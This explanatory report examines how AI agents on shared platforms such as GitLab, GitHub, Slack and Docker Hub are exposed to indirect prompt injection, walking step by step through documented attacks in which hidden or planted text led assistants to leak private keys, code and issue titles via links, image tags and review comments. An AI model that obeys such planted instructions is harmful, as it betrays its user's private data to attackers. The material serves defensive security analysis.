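# How AI agents on shared platforms are exposed to public content from outside the customer's organisation

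## What an AI agent may read on a shared platform

GitLab.com, GitHub, Slack and Docker Hub are each multi-tenant platforms, where many customers share one running service. Each customer is a tenant, with its own members and projects, channels or files. GitLab and GitHub host source code and the discussion around it. People report bugs and ask for changes in issues, and propose code changes in merge requests, which GitHub calls pull requests. Slack carries workplace messages, and Docker Hub distributes packaged software.

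An AI agent on a shared platform is a program in which a language model takes a task in ordinary language, chooses the steps and carries them out with tools, such as those for searching, opening files, running commands and posting comments. It often gets its permission to read from the person who started it. That person can usually read far more than their employer's own projects, because much of the material on a shared platform is public. Strangers write most of this public material, and they can include passages addressed to the agent instead of to human readers.

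### Members and readers

On GitLab.com, a customer's work sits in a top-level group, the outermost container for its projects. An organisation account serves the same purpose on GitHub. GitLab's *Groups* explains that a top-level group can hold subgroups, and that anyone with access to a group gets access to all the projects in it.

Every project also has one of the three visibility levels defined in GitLab's *Project and group visibility*. Only members can clone (copy in full) a private project. Any signed-in user can clone an internal project, though GitLab does not offer that level on GitLab.com. Anyone can clone a public project without signing in.

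So a person can read a project without being a member of it. Write u for a user, M(u) for everything that the user's memberships open, and P for everything public on the platform. The user's read scope, the set of resources the user can read, is then

R(u) = M(u) ∪ P

where ∪ means that a resource counts if it is in either set. P does not depend on u. A day-old account with no memberships has all of it, and so does a senior engineer at a bank. An agent that runs with its user's rights has the read scope R(u) and inherits P whole. An employer who trims the user's memberships shrinks M(u) and leaves the agent's exposure to strangers where it was.

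A user account on GitLab.com also belongs to the entire service rather than to any one group, as GitLab explains in its notes on configuring its AI features. GitLab's *Organization* (2023), a design document that the company still updates, reports that about 78% of users belong to only one top-level group and that 85% of top-level groups are public. M(u) therefore usually lies within a single customer. The 85% figure overstates how much content is public, since a public group can contain private projects, but P still includes content from a great many unrelated owners.

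### Why platforms leave public reading open

Blocking the agent from reading a public page would not hide the page from its user, who could open it in a browser and paste the text into the chat.

Ordinary work also depends on reading public content. Most software includes open-source libraries that outsiders maintain, and when a new release of a library breaks a build, the explanation may well be in the library's issues. GitLab built its features to work across organisations. According to GitLab's *Cells*, a plan for dividing the service into separately stored parts, to-do lists, project menus and references between issues could until now point to anything in the system. GitLab's *Organization Isolation* describes what customers would lose if organisations were strictly separated. For example, they could no longer relate an issue to one in another organisation or share a project with another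 organisation's group, and an issue would no longer get an automatic note when someone outside the organisation mentioned it. GitLab intends to keep the shared arrangement indefinitely, in part so that a single pool of users can contribute to open-source projects.

An account with narrower read access can also cause routine failures. In *Gitlab with repositoryDependencies*, a support thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, an agent's changes triggered a build that needed a shared template from a second project. The build failed because it ran under an account that GitLab ties to a single project, which could not read the template. The suggested workaround was for the user to rerun the build as themselves, which restores the wider access. Both projects were in the same group, so the case illustrates the problems of narrow read access in general more than those of blocking content from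 outside the organisation.

These arguments are mostly about keeping information secret, and public text is not secret. They don't address how the text can affect an agent that reads it.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that once a model retrieves web pages, emails or files, an attacker can reach it without access to the conversation, by writing text where the model is likely to find it. People had previously assumed that an attacker would type to the model directly. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, then running on GPT-4, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. They argued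 that processing untrusted text had become comparable to running arbitrary code. They also listed code that a developer imports from a repository as a place where an attacker could hide instructions.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison recalls naming prompt injection after this attack. The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the query's structure first and the database then treats the user's input only as a value, never as a command. This remedy does not carry over to prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that SQL has a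 grammar that lets a parser tell commands from data, while natural language does not.

A language model takes in text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, which contains both the user's request and the stranger's issue. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instruction and only ever predicts the next token. David C therefore doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting on their behalf.

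Developers label each part of the sequence by its source, such as the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels varied, the probes could not learn from anything else. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, with and without its labels. Removing the labels lowered the readings for the model's own reasoning only from 85% to 83%. The style of the text was enough to produce these readings, and when style and label conflicted, the readings followed the style. An agent also gives a stranger's text some of the user's authority if it is written the way a user writes. Across 1,000 attempts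 to make an agent send out data, attackers succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

Models have nonetheless become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 model, and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. In 129 test scenarios with browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 worked. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

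A 2% rate is low for a single conversation but less comforting on a public platform, where an attacker can post a text in hundreds of places with almost no effort, then revise it and post it again. Willison is suspicious of filtering products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. The falling success rates give some reason to doubt the "always", but a customer cannot check in advance which text will get through. The paper advises treating the model as an untrusted component and relying on isolation boundaries, which are rules that software outside the model enforces on what an agent can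 read, write or connect to.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can do only the harm that its access and tools allow. It can be used to steal data if it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with the read scope R(u) already has the first two, because M(u) includes private data and P includes text written by strangers.

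Moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it is called exfiltration, and it is easy to accidentally give an agent a way to do this. Any tool that makes web requests is enough. An image that the chat window loads or a link that the user clicks is also enough, since the web address can carry stolen text to the attacker's server. Vendors have usually responded to a reported attack by closing the particular route it used.

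GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* uses Willison's name for a different list.

| Willison | GitLab |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | Access to sensitive systems: reading private data or modifying external systems |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Exposure to untrusted content |
| Ability to communicate externally | Autonomous action without approval |

GitLab's list covers sabotage as well as data theft. An agent that can delete issues without asking but cannot send data to the outside world meets all of GitLab's conditions, and a planted instruction could make it wipe out a project's records. The same agent does not meet all of Willison's conditions, because his list requires a way for data to leave.

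An agent might read private code and public issues and ask its user to approve every write. That approval counts as removing an element on GitLab's list, but every element on Willison's list is still present as long as data can get out, and the approval helps only if a request appears and the user reads it carefully. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which no request appeared. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running ping, a command for testing a connection. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to ping as part of an address, and the routine lookup of that address sent them to the attacker.

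Users are also being asked to approve fewer actions. Willison records in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude Code takes many actions without asking first.

GitLab uses its own definition inconsistently. In the risk table on the same page, it replaces autonomous action with external communication and rates some agents as having the full trifecta even though a human approves what they write. There, GitLab treats approval as an added safeguard rather than as something that removes part of the trifecta, which is closer to Willison's view.

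### Outside projects and outside contributions

An agent can encounter a stranger's text in an outside project, a public project whose owner is not part of the customer's organisation. GitLab acknowledges this exposure for its own agents. The owner of an outside project controls every file in it, and the attack begins when someone else's agent reads those files. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a clean-looking GitHub repository exposed Claude Code users to risks including stolen credentials and a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine.

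People outside an organisation can also raise issues in its public projects and comment on them, as GitLab notes in an older design document. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* summarises an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner built on this kind of outside contribution. It used GitHub's MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools for reading and writing on GitHub. A stranger files an issue in the user's public repository, and the user asks the agent to look at the issues. The agent reads the stranger's issue, follows the instructions in it, reads the user's private repositories and opens a pull request that reveals the names of those repositories.

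An attacker using an outside project has to wait for a victim or lure one in, while an attacker contributing to the customer's own public project can choose the victim. An outside project is in P but not in M(u), unless the user has joined it, whereas the customer's own public project is in both. If a platform narrowed an agent's access from R(u) to M(u), the agent could no longer read the outside project but could still read a stranger's issue in the customer's project. Maintainers cannot simply refuse to read such issues, because open-source projects depend on bug reports and patches from strangers.

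### The case for blocking

A public page can be riskier for an agent to read than for its user, so the user's ability to open the page is not enough reason to let the agent read it. If someone plants instructions in a comment, a developer who reads it sees an odd comment, but an agent may follow the instructions with the developer's permissions before anyone has looked.

GitLab suggests that agents with write access to many places read only from a controlled environment, such as the folder a developer has open in an editor, so that attackers cannot reach them through public issues or merge requests. This is sensible but does not remove all risk, because such a folder often contains imported libraries, which Greshake and colleagues had already identified as a place to hide attacks.

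GitLab reports that some GitLab.com customers want hard boundaries against outside users and less distraction from outside data. It plans to let organisations choose isolation, which will stop them reading from or writing to any other organisation. The company has already blocked outside material in its catalogue of ready-made agents. GitLab's *Admin Control to Restrict External/Public Catalog Content* describes a setting that hides public agents made outside the customer's group, on the grounds that an external author could change an agent's instructions at any time after a customer had switched it on.

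David C describes a middle course, a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. An agent could then read a stranger's issue, but it would lose access to private repositories for the length of that task. The rule allows public reading and also protects against outside contributions, which blocking alone does not do. It would hinder tasks that need private and public material at once, such as checking private code against a bug report in a public library. How much a customer loses under either this rule or blocking probably depends on how many of its tasks are like that.

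### Tenant-isolation failures

Tenant isolation can stay intact when an agent reads an outside project or an outside contribution. Isolation fails when a faulty permission check lets a user u read a resource outside R(u), so that one customer's private data becomes readable to another. GitLab says its design must avoid this kind of leakage between organisations. In an indirect prompt injection, every read can fall inside R(u) and every permission check can give the right answer. The private data leaks because an agent that is allowed to read it then sends or posts it where the attacker can read it. The two problems need different repairs. An engineer can correct a faulty check, but after an injection there may be no faulty check, and someone has to remove access that the agent was supposed to have.

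## Slack AI and Docker's assistant: text from strangers' channels and image pages

In August 2024 a security firm showed how to steal a secret from a private Slack channel without bypassing any permission checks. The attack used Slack AI, which answers questions about a customer's messages. In 2025 researchers at two other firms found a similar weakness in Ask Gordon, an assistant Docker was testing in its desktop software. Ask Gordon could read whatever publishers wrote about their software on Docker Hub. Slack and Docker both changed their products in response. Judging by their documentation, both assistants can still read the kind of public text used in the attacks.

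### What "public" means on Slack

A Slack customer's conversations take place in a workspace, which contains channels and direct messages. Members of the workspace can search and read all its public channels, including ones they have never joined. A private channel or a direct message is open only to the people in it. The private conversations that user u belongs to make up M(u), and the public part of the read scope shrinks from the whole platform to P_w, the public channels of workspace w:

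R(u) = M(u) ∪ P_w

Anyone with a free account can add public content to GitLab.com or Docker Hub. On Slack, an attacker normally needs an account in the user's workspace, so the strangers are fellow members the user may never have met.

Slack AI answers questions by searching R(u). Ranking software picks out the most relevant messages, and a language model receives them with the question and writes a reply, a technique Slack calls retrieval-augmented generation. The model's context, the text it works from when it answers, can therefore contain both a private note and a message from an unknown colleague's channel.

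### PromptArmor's attack

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the security firm's account of its findings, describes five steps.

1. A developer saves an API key, a kind of password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members.
2. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts one message. The message looks like a record of the same key. It tells the model to reply with an error notice and a link for logging in again, and to put the real key into the link's address.
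3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. Both messages mention it, so the search returns both and the model receives them together.
4. The model does what the attacker's message asks. The developer sees an error notice with a link, and the link's address now contains the key.
5. The developer clicks. The browser sends the whole address to the attacker's server, and the attacker reads the key in the server's log.

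Slack AI reads the private channel on the developer's behalf, as it should, and the planted message gets the model to copy what it finds there. The developer's click then sends the copied data out, although the attacker never gains access to the channel. All three parts of the lethal trifecta are therefore present.

An attacker has to guess what someone will ask, because a planted message has no effect unless a search returns it. In the demonstration, the planted message named the service that the key belonged to. The developer's query also returned other messages about API keys, which PromptArmor took as a sign that an attacker might not have to name the secret. That seems plausible, though the firm did not demonstrate it. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, stressed that the key was only an example and that attackers had many opportunities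 to plant such text. An attacker can also use one channel to hold messages aimed at many questions.

A second demonstration needed no secret. The attacker's message named a person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked Slack AI for that person's messages, the answer included a link to the attacker's website, again worded as a request to log in. An attacker can therefore choose the victim to some extent, by naming someone whose messages the victim is likely to ask about.

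### An answer that leaves out its source

Slack AI's answers include numbered citations, which should point to every message used in the answer. In the key theft, the answer cited only the developer's own private message. The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of search results. A developer who checked the citation would have found their own note with the correct key, and nothing leading to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the attack was very difficult to trace.

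In the phishing demonstration the citation did point to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called the behaviour "fairly stochastic" but did not establish the cause. The model may have written the citations itself as part of its answer. If so, the sources it cited could differ from the messages it received, and a planted message could include an instruction not to cite it. A log kept by the search software would avoid this problem, because that software determines which messages the model receives.

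Slack's current documentation is slightly inconsistent about whether AI answers cite their sources. In its guide to AI features, Slack says that search answers include citations to the messages or files behind them, but on its security page it says only that responses "may include citations". Search answers disappear once the user leaves them, and Slack does not store them on devices or servers. This protects privacy but prevents an investigator from going back to the answer that contained the link.

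### Slack's reply and the patch

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024 and answered two rounds of questions. On 19 August Slack replied that it considered the evidence insufficient. Slack wrote that the information the user asked for in PromptArmor's first video was in a public channel, as the reference under the answer showed. It added that all members of a workspace can search public channels without joining them, and called this "intended behavior."

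Slack's reply was right about permissions, since the developer was entitled to read every message that Slack AI retrieved. But it did not address what happens when the model follows instructions in one of those messages, and Willison took this as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. Some of the confusion may have been about the evidence. Willison also found the attack "a little hard to follow", and Slack's reviewers seem to have relied on a citation to work out where the information came from. In the version that PromptArmor published, the key was in a private channel.

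PromptArmor publicly disclosed the flaw on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) described a scenario in which, "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an account in the same workspace could phish other users for certain data. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. That is some reassurance, but victims are unlikely to report an attack when the citations omit the attacker's message.

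The attack worked only if the attacker had an account in the workspace and a user asked a question that brought up the planted message, then clicked a link. The account requirement gives more protection in some workspaces than in others. In a ten-person company, the attacker would have to be a close colleague or someone using a colleague's account. At a large university, the attacker could be a stranger. Stanford University IT's *Stanford Slack AI* tells users that the feature draws on all public channels in their workspaces, "even those you haven't joined". PromptArmor argued that insiders were already a known danger on Slack, citing past leaks at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter.

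Slack also presented the attack as phishing. Its spokesperson told ITPro, in *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, that an attacker could have tricked another user into sharing sensitive data "by crafting a phishing link". That describes the last step but omits that Slack's own assistant supplied the link, in answer to a question the user had chosen to ask. The usual advice to distrust messages from strangers would therefore not have helped. Neither statement explains what the patch changed.

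PromptArmor's demonstrations all took place inside a single workspace. They show an assistant reading channels that its user had not joined, but not reading across customers. On the day of PromptArmor's first report, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents as well as messages. An outsider with no account might then get instructions to the assistant by hiding them in white text in a PDF that an employee downloaded and uploaded to Slack. PromptArmor had done its testing before the change and did not try this, but considered it highly likely to work. According to Slack's help pages, its AI search still includes files by default, though a workspace's owners and admins can restrict this.

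### Public channels in Slack today

Slack has kept the rule it defended in 2024. Its guide says AI responses draw on public channels and on the private channels and direct messages the user belongs to. The company promises that an AI search will never return anything an ordinary search would not. The promise concerns secrecy, and PromptArmor's attack would not have broken it.

Slack lists its protections against injection separately, under the heading Slack AI Guardrails. They include "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection, filtering of web addresses to prevent phishing, and checks on the format of the output. A good address filter would have stopped the link in PromptArmor's demonstration, but it is unclear from Slack's August 2024 statements whether the patch was such a filter. None of the listed measures removes public channels the user hasn't joined from the search.

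Agents made by other companies can now search Slack too. On 17 February 2026 Slack (2026) released an MCP server and the Real-time Search API, which returns messages and files that match an app's query. Permission to search public channels is required for every app that uses the API. Permission to search private channels and direct messages is optional and needs the user's consent, which the user can later withdraw. According to Slack's *search:read.public scope*, the user must belong to the workspace to search a public channel but doesn't have to belong to the channel.

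These rules are better at protecting secrets than at shielding the agent from untrusted text. A user can keep an agent out of private channels, but cannot restrict it to private channels to avoid text from unknown colleagues. An app can specify which types of channel to search in each request, so its developer could exclude public ones, but the customer would not control that restriction.

The place where the user calls the agent also matters. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* sets out different limits for different places:

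| Where the user calls the agent | What the search can return |
|---|---|
| A public channel | Public channels only, even if the user has consented to more |
| A private channel or group message | That conversation, plus all public channels in the same workspace |
| A channel shared with another organisation | That channel only |

The first limit keeps private Slack messages out of the search results, so a planted message can't make the agent leak any from there. Slack presumably adopted it to stop the agent repeating private information in front of the whole channel, but it also helps against injection. The second limit still allows the combination that PromptArmor exploited, although it puts only one private conversation at risk. An app that runs outside Slack with the user's authorisation can search every type of conversation the user has consented to.

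It may also be easier for an attacker to get a message in front of an agent than the 2024 demonstration suggests. On plans that include Slack's AI search, a query phrased as a question returns messages on the same topic even if they share no keywords with it, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the user's exact words. Slack also suggests that apps give the model more context by fetching the rest of a thread or a channel's latest 50 messages, which can include text unrelated to the question.

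Some of that text can come from another customer. Slack Connect lets separate organisations share a channel, and Slack confirms that the Real-time Search API retrieves results from these channels. A message from someone at a supplier or client could appear in the results even when the user calls the agent outside the shared channel. This exposure is much narrower than that from a public issue on GitHub, because the organisations have agreed to share the channel.

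Agents can also do more with what they read. Slack's MCP server has tools for sending messages and uploading files, whereas the 2024 attack could only display a link that a user had to click. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explains that Slack by default visits links in messages from users and apps to show a preview. If an injected agent posts a link with private data in its address, that visit can deliver the data to the attacker before anyone clicks.

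### Ask Gordon and Docker Hub

Docker packages a program and everything it needs to run into an image. A running copy of an image is a container. Publishers share images through repositories on Docker Hub. They write the description on each repository's page and can attach labels, which are short pieces of metadata, to the image itself. A user may know nothing about a publisher except a username.

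Ask Gordon, now called Gordon, answers questions about images and containers in Docker Desktop and on the command line. According to Docker's *Ask Gordon*, it was off by default and "not production-ready" during its test period. It could view every image on the user's machine and, when run from the command line, the files in the folder where the user started it.

*Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker* (Cohen, 2025) describes how the security firm Pillar Security attacked Gordon, Docker's assistant, through a repository description containing a short line that pointed to an outside web page. When the researchers asked Gordon to describe the repository, it read the line, fetched the page and followed the longer instructions there. It called the tools that list the user's software builds and read their logs, then sent the results and the chat history to the researchers' server as part of a web address.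 The captured request contained full chat logs and the identifiers and statuses of builds. The attack took seconds, and Gordon never asked for permission.

Unlike the Slack attack, the Docker attack needed no click. The user did have to ask about the attacker's repository, whereas Slack AI's search found the attacker's channel without being directed to it. Because the main instructions are on an outside page, the attacker can change them at any time, and a reviewer checking Docker Hub will find only an ordinary-looking line. Cohen attributes the attack's success partly to how ordinary that line looks, since a suggestion to fetch further details fits the job of describing a repository.

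Cohen also argues that the attack would have worked even if Docker had let Gordon contact only approved domains, because the first instruction was on Docker Hub itself. A list of approved domains would not have blocked that instruction. But the demonstrated attack also had to fetch a page from an outside server and send data to one, and a strict list would have blocked both steps. The attacker would have had to fit all the instructions into the description and find a way to send the data out through an approved site.

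Another firm, Noma Security, found that an attacker could target Gordon through image labels. Sasi Levi, its security research lead, told The Hacker News (2026) that Gordon passed instructions from a label to the MCP Gateway, the software between the assistant and its tools, and that the gateway carried them out without any check. By Noma's account, an attacker could run commands with the victim's Docker privileges in cloud and command-line settings. In Docker Desktop, where Gordon had only read access, the attacker could extract details of containers, configuration and the network. The Hacker News presents the command-running attack as hypothetical. The evidence for data theft is stronger because Pillar Security recorded the data leaving.

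### Docker's fix

In Docker Desktop 4.50.0, released on 6 November 2025, Gordon stopped displaying pictures from addresses that a user provides. SecurityWeek describes this as a block on data theft through image tags, the code that makes a program load a picture from a given address. Gordon also began to ask for confirmation before running any MCP tool, whether built in or added by the user. This would have interrupted Pillar Security's attack when Gordon tried to fetch the outside page.

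Docker listed both changes under bug fixes and enhancements, although its release notes for other versions have a separate security heading. Its list of security announcements has no entries between versions 4.49.0 and 4.54.0. According to Cohen, the flaw also received no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, because Gordon was still in beta. A company that relies on security notices to decide when to upgrade would have had no reason to do so quickly.

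Gordon left beta on 19 May 2026. According to Docker's *Gordon's permission model*, it now needs approval by default to run shell commands, change files or fetch information from the internet. A user can also approve a tool for the rest of a session. In Docker's example, the user gives this approval for a command that lists containers, and Gordon then deletes the stopped ones without further approval, because the approval covers all shell commands. Users can turn off all the checks in what Docker calls YOLO mode.

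### What the assistants could still read

Docker's fix limited what Gordon could do after reading a hostile description, but Gordon could still read such descriptions. Docker mentions in its notes for a March 2026 version that Gordon now signs in before making requests to Docker Hub, so it evidently still contacts the site. Gordon also has more access to private material than it did in the beta. It can now read files without approval even when they are outside the folder where the user started it, though administrators can set boundaries.

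Docker later reduced the private data that an attacker could steal through Gordon. *Data privacy and Gordon* describes software that looks for about 240 patterns, such as access keys and card numbers, and blanks out any matches before Gordon processes a request. This could catch a key like the one in the Slack demonstration, but it would let through most of the chat history and build statuses that Pillar Security captured.

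Slack's patch is harder to judge because the company did not describe it. The documented search rules still let Slack AI read public channels the user has not joined, so the patch does not appear to have narrowed R(u).

Both companies could instead have restricted what their assistants read. Cohen suggests treating repository metadata as text for display only, or refusing to follow web addresses found in it. The first would probably stop Gordon from summarising repositories, while the second seems a small loss. Slack could similarly leave out public channels the user has not joined whenever a search also covers private messages. That would have stopped PromptArmor's attack, in which the developer had never joined the attacker's channel. But people often search because they do not know which channel has the answer, and an attacker could still post in a channel that everyone joins, though more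 people would see the message there.

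## GitLab Duo Chat and Copilot Chat: private code leaked through hidden text in public projects

GitLab Duo Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat are assistants built into the sites where developers read and discuss code. They answer questions about the page a user has open, and both can fetch other material the user can read. In 2025 Omer Mayraz of the security firm Legit Security got each of them to send private data to an outside server by placing instructions in public projects, in text that a person looking at the page would not notice.

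The Slack attack needed an account in the victim's workspace, but one attack on GitLab's assistant needed no account at all.

### Text that only the assistant reads

GitLab stores a comment as its author typed it, then converts it into HTML, the language of web pages, for display. Some of the text can disappear in the conversion. GitLab's AI features worked from the stored version, so they could read text that the page didn't show. A researcher who goes by joaxcar reported this in April 2024 in *AI features reads unsanitized content when handling descriptions and comments*, submitted through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive security reports from outsiders.

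GitLab removes script tags from comments before displaying them, because the tags can hold program code. joaxcar put instructions inside such a tag, so the comment looked harmless on the page, but GitLab's summary feature followed the hidden instructions almost every time. GitLab's Service Desk also turns incoming emails into issues, so joaxcar could email hidden text to a project without an account. When the victim asked Duo Chat to summarise the new issue, it replied with a false notice about accepting terms and a link to the attacker's page.

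joaxcar suggested that the AI should work only from what the user sees. Attackers could still plant instructions, but people would have a chance to spot them. The rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, describes instructions in white letters on GitLab's white page, which Mayraz produced with a feature for typesetting mathematics. Such text survives the conversion to HTML, and only its colour hides it. Mayraz also used invisible Unicode characters, in one case inside a web address in a source file, and base16, an encoding that turns words into a meaningless-looking string of digits and letters.

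Mayraz hid instructions in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, in commit messages (the notes developers attach to saved changes) and in source code. Duo responded to them in all of these places. It drew on the whole page to give a useful answer, and a stranger could have written any part of that page.

Hiding text on GitHub is easy because the site offers it as a feature. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* cites GitHub's own documentation on hiding content in an HTML comment, which web browsers do not display. Mayraz hid instructions for Copilot this way in the description of a pull request. The repository's owner got the usual notification, without the hidden text, and Copilot followed the instructions when a different user asked about the pull request.

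### Links and images as a way out

Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple text format that the chat window turns into formatted text, links and pictures. An attacker can use the address of a link or picture to carry private data out. A link sends the data only if the user clicks it, but a picture sends it as soon as the chat window loads the image. In June 2024, a researcher found an image leak of this kind in Copilot Chat for the code editor VS Code, and GitHub fixed it by blocking images from untrusted domains. Willison had already recorded similar leaks in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and other products.

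GitLab had already received a report about links in March 2024. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) described a hidden comment on a public issue that told Duo to read an issue in a private project and put its contents into a link. A user who asked Duo about the public issue got a link offering a full summary, and clicking it sent the private text to the attacker's site. In the demonstration, that text included an access token, which works like a password. The same method could leak internal comments, which GitLab hides from the public even on public issues.

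The attack worked about one time in three, and the version that reached into a private project needed the victim to ask two questions. joaxcar thought GitLab would struggle to stop the model following planted instructions, and proposed changes to the chat window instead. GitLab could stop displaying text as links, allow links only to approved domains, or warn users before they left the site. Any of these would work however the attacker worded the instructions, because they apply after the model has finished writing.

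### How Duo leaked a private merge request

Mayraz reported a stronger attack to GitLab on 12 February 2025. It needed one ordinary question and no click.

Mayraz hid instructions in a source file that was part of a merge request for a public project. Acting as the victim, he then asked Duo about the file. Duo has the same rights as the person using it, so it could read everything the victim could, R(u). It followed the hidden instructions and copied the code changes from a merge request in a private project. It then converted them to base64, an encoding that lets any data fit into a web address, and wrote an image tag whose address pointed to Legit Security's server and contained the encoded code. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to that server.

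The chat window should have shown the image tag as text, but it rendered the image instead. It displayed Duo's answers line by line as the model produced them, and formatted each part before the whole answer had arrived. A tag that was outside a code block, or that arrived before the window had detected one, could become a live part of the page. The answer also went through DOMPurify, a widely used filter that removes dangerous HTML. DOMPurify removes scripts well, but by default it allows images, forms and links because web pages contain so many harmless ones.

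The demonstration assumed that the attacker knew the address of the private merge request. Willison's summary, also titled *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, quotes the planted text, which included the full address. A stranger would have to learn or guess the names of the victim's group and project. This is easier for a former employee or contractor, and a company's project names often appear in its public code, but it is still a real obstacle to attacking victims at random.

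Legit Security argued that the same technique could expose confidential issues, such as one describing a zero-day (a flaw with no fix yet). It did not report testing this on GitLab, but joaxcar had already extracted a private issue with a less convenient method, so the claim is credible.

### What GitLab's patch changed

GitLab (2025) released a patch on 7 April 2025, less than eight weeks after Mayraz's report. The chat window now disables links unless they lead to GitLab's documentation site, gitlab.com or the domain of the customer's own GitLab installation. According to Legit Security, it also does not display images and forms that point outside gitlab.com.

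This is close to the list of approved domains that joaxcar proposed almost 13 months earlier. One of the test prompts a developer wrote for GitLab's fix is nearly identical to the planted text in joaxcar's report, so GitLab seems to have had the older attack in mind too.

The patch closed only the route from the chat window to an outside server. Duo could still read a stranger's text and the user's private projects in the same conversation. Some of Mayraz's other demonstrations didn't use that route. In these, hidden text made Duo recommend code containing a malicious JavaScript package and describe a malicious merge request as safe. Such attacks work when the user trusts Duo's answer, so filtering web addresses doesn't stop them.

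Accounts differ on whether GitLab considered the remaining problem, prompt injection, a security issue. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reports that GitLab told Legit Security it was not one, because it did not directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. Legit Security's post now says that GitLab acknowledged the injection as a security issue and fixed it along with the HTML flaw. But the post does not describe a fix for the injection, and the published patch only changes what the chat window displays. GitLab's *Securing AI together*, published by the end of July 2025, describes instructions hidden in comments and code as a threat that could steer an AI's recommendations or make it act on its own.

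### A leak through Duo's own review

On 1 June 2025, less than two months after the patch, another HackerOne user showed that an attacker did not need outside servers. *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) describes the method, which used a feature in which Duo reviews a merge request and posts the review as a comment.

A public project on GitLab can contain confidential issues, which only authorised members can open. Members often link to these issues in public discussions, but an outsider who follows the link can't see even the issue's title. In rogerace's demonstration, a public merge request contained such a link, and an outsider added a comment asking Duo to include the title of any linked issue in its review. A project member then asked Duo for a review. Duo could look up the issue because the member could, and it put the title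 in a public review, which the outsider could read by refreshing the page.

A member who saw the stranger's request would probably have deleted it, so rogerace hid it with a type of link meant for wiki pages, leaving only a short greeting visible. rogerace had previously reported this way of hiding text to GitLab, which closed the report as informative. rogerace thought that was reasonable, because at the time the trick only let users hide part of their own comments. It became useful to attackers once an AI read the hidden text.

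rogerace demonstrated the leak of only an issue's title, in a group that had turned on experimental features, and rated the effect on confidentiality as low "for now". In tests without the planted comment, Duo at most reminded people to check the linked issue and did not reveal its title, which shows that the comment caused the leak.

Blocking outside images would not have prevented this leak, because the data left in a comment on gitlab.com, posted by a feature designed to post comments. A better safeguard would limit what Duo reads according to who will see its answer, so that a review on a public page could draw only on public material. Slack already has such a rule for agents that a user calls from a public channel. The rule would make GitLab's reviews worse, since Duo could no longer check a change against the confidential issue that explains it.

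GitLab (2025) released its fix on 12 November, more than five months after the report, and listed the flaw as CVE-2025-6945. The flaw scored 3.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command* (2025), the public record for that CVE number, links the flaw to rogerace's report and to GitLab's issue 552611. Neither notice explains how the fix works. GitLab used the words "prompt injection" in the title of its entry, which shows that it can treat prompt injection as a vulnerability.

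### CamoLeak on GitHub

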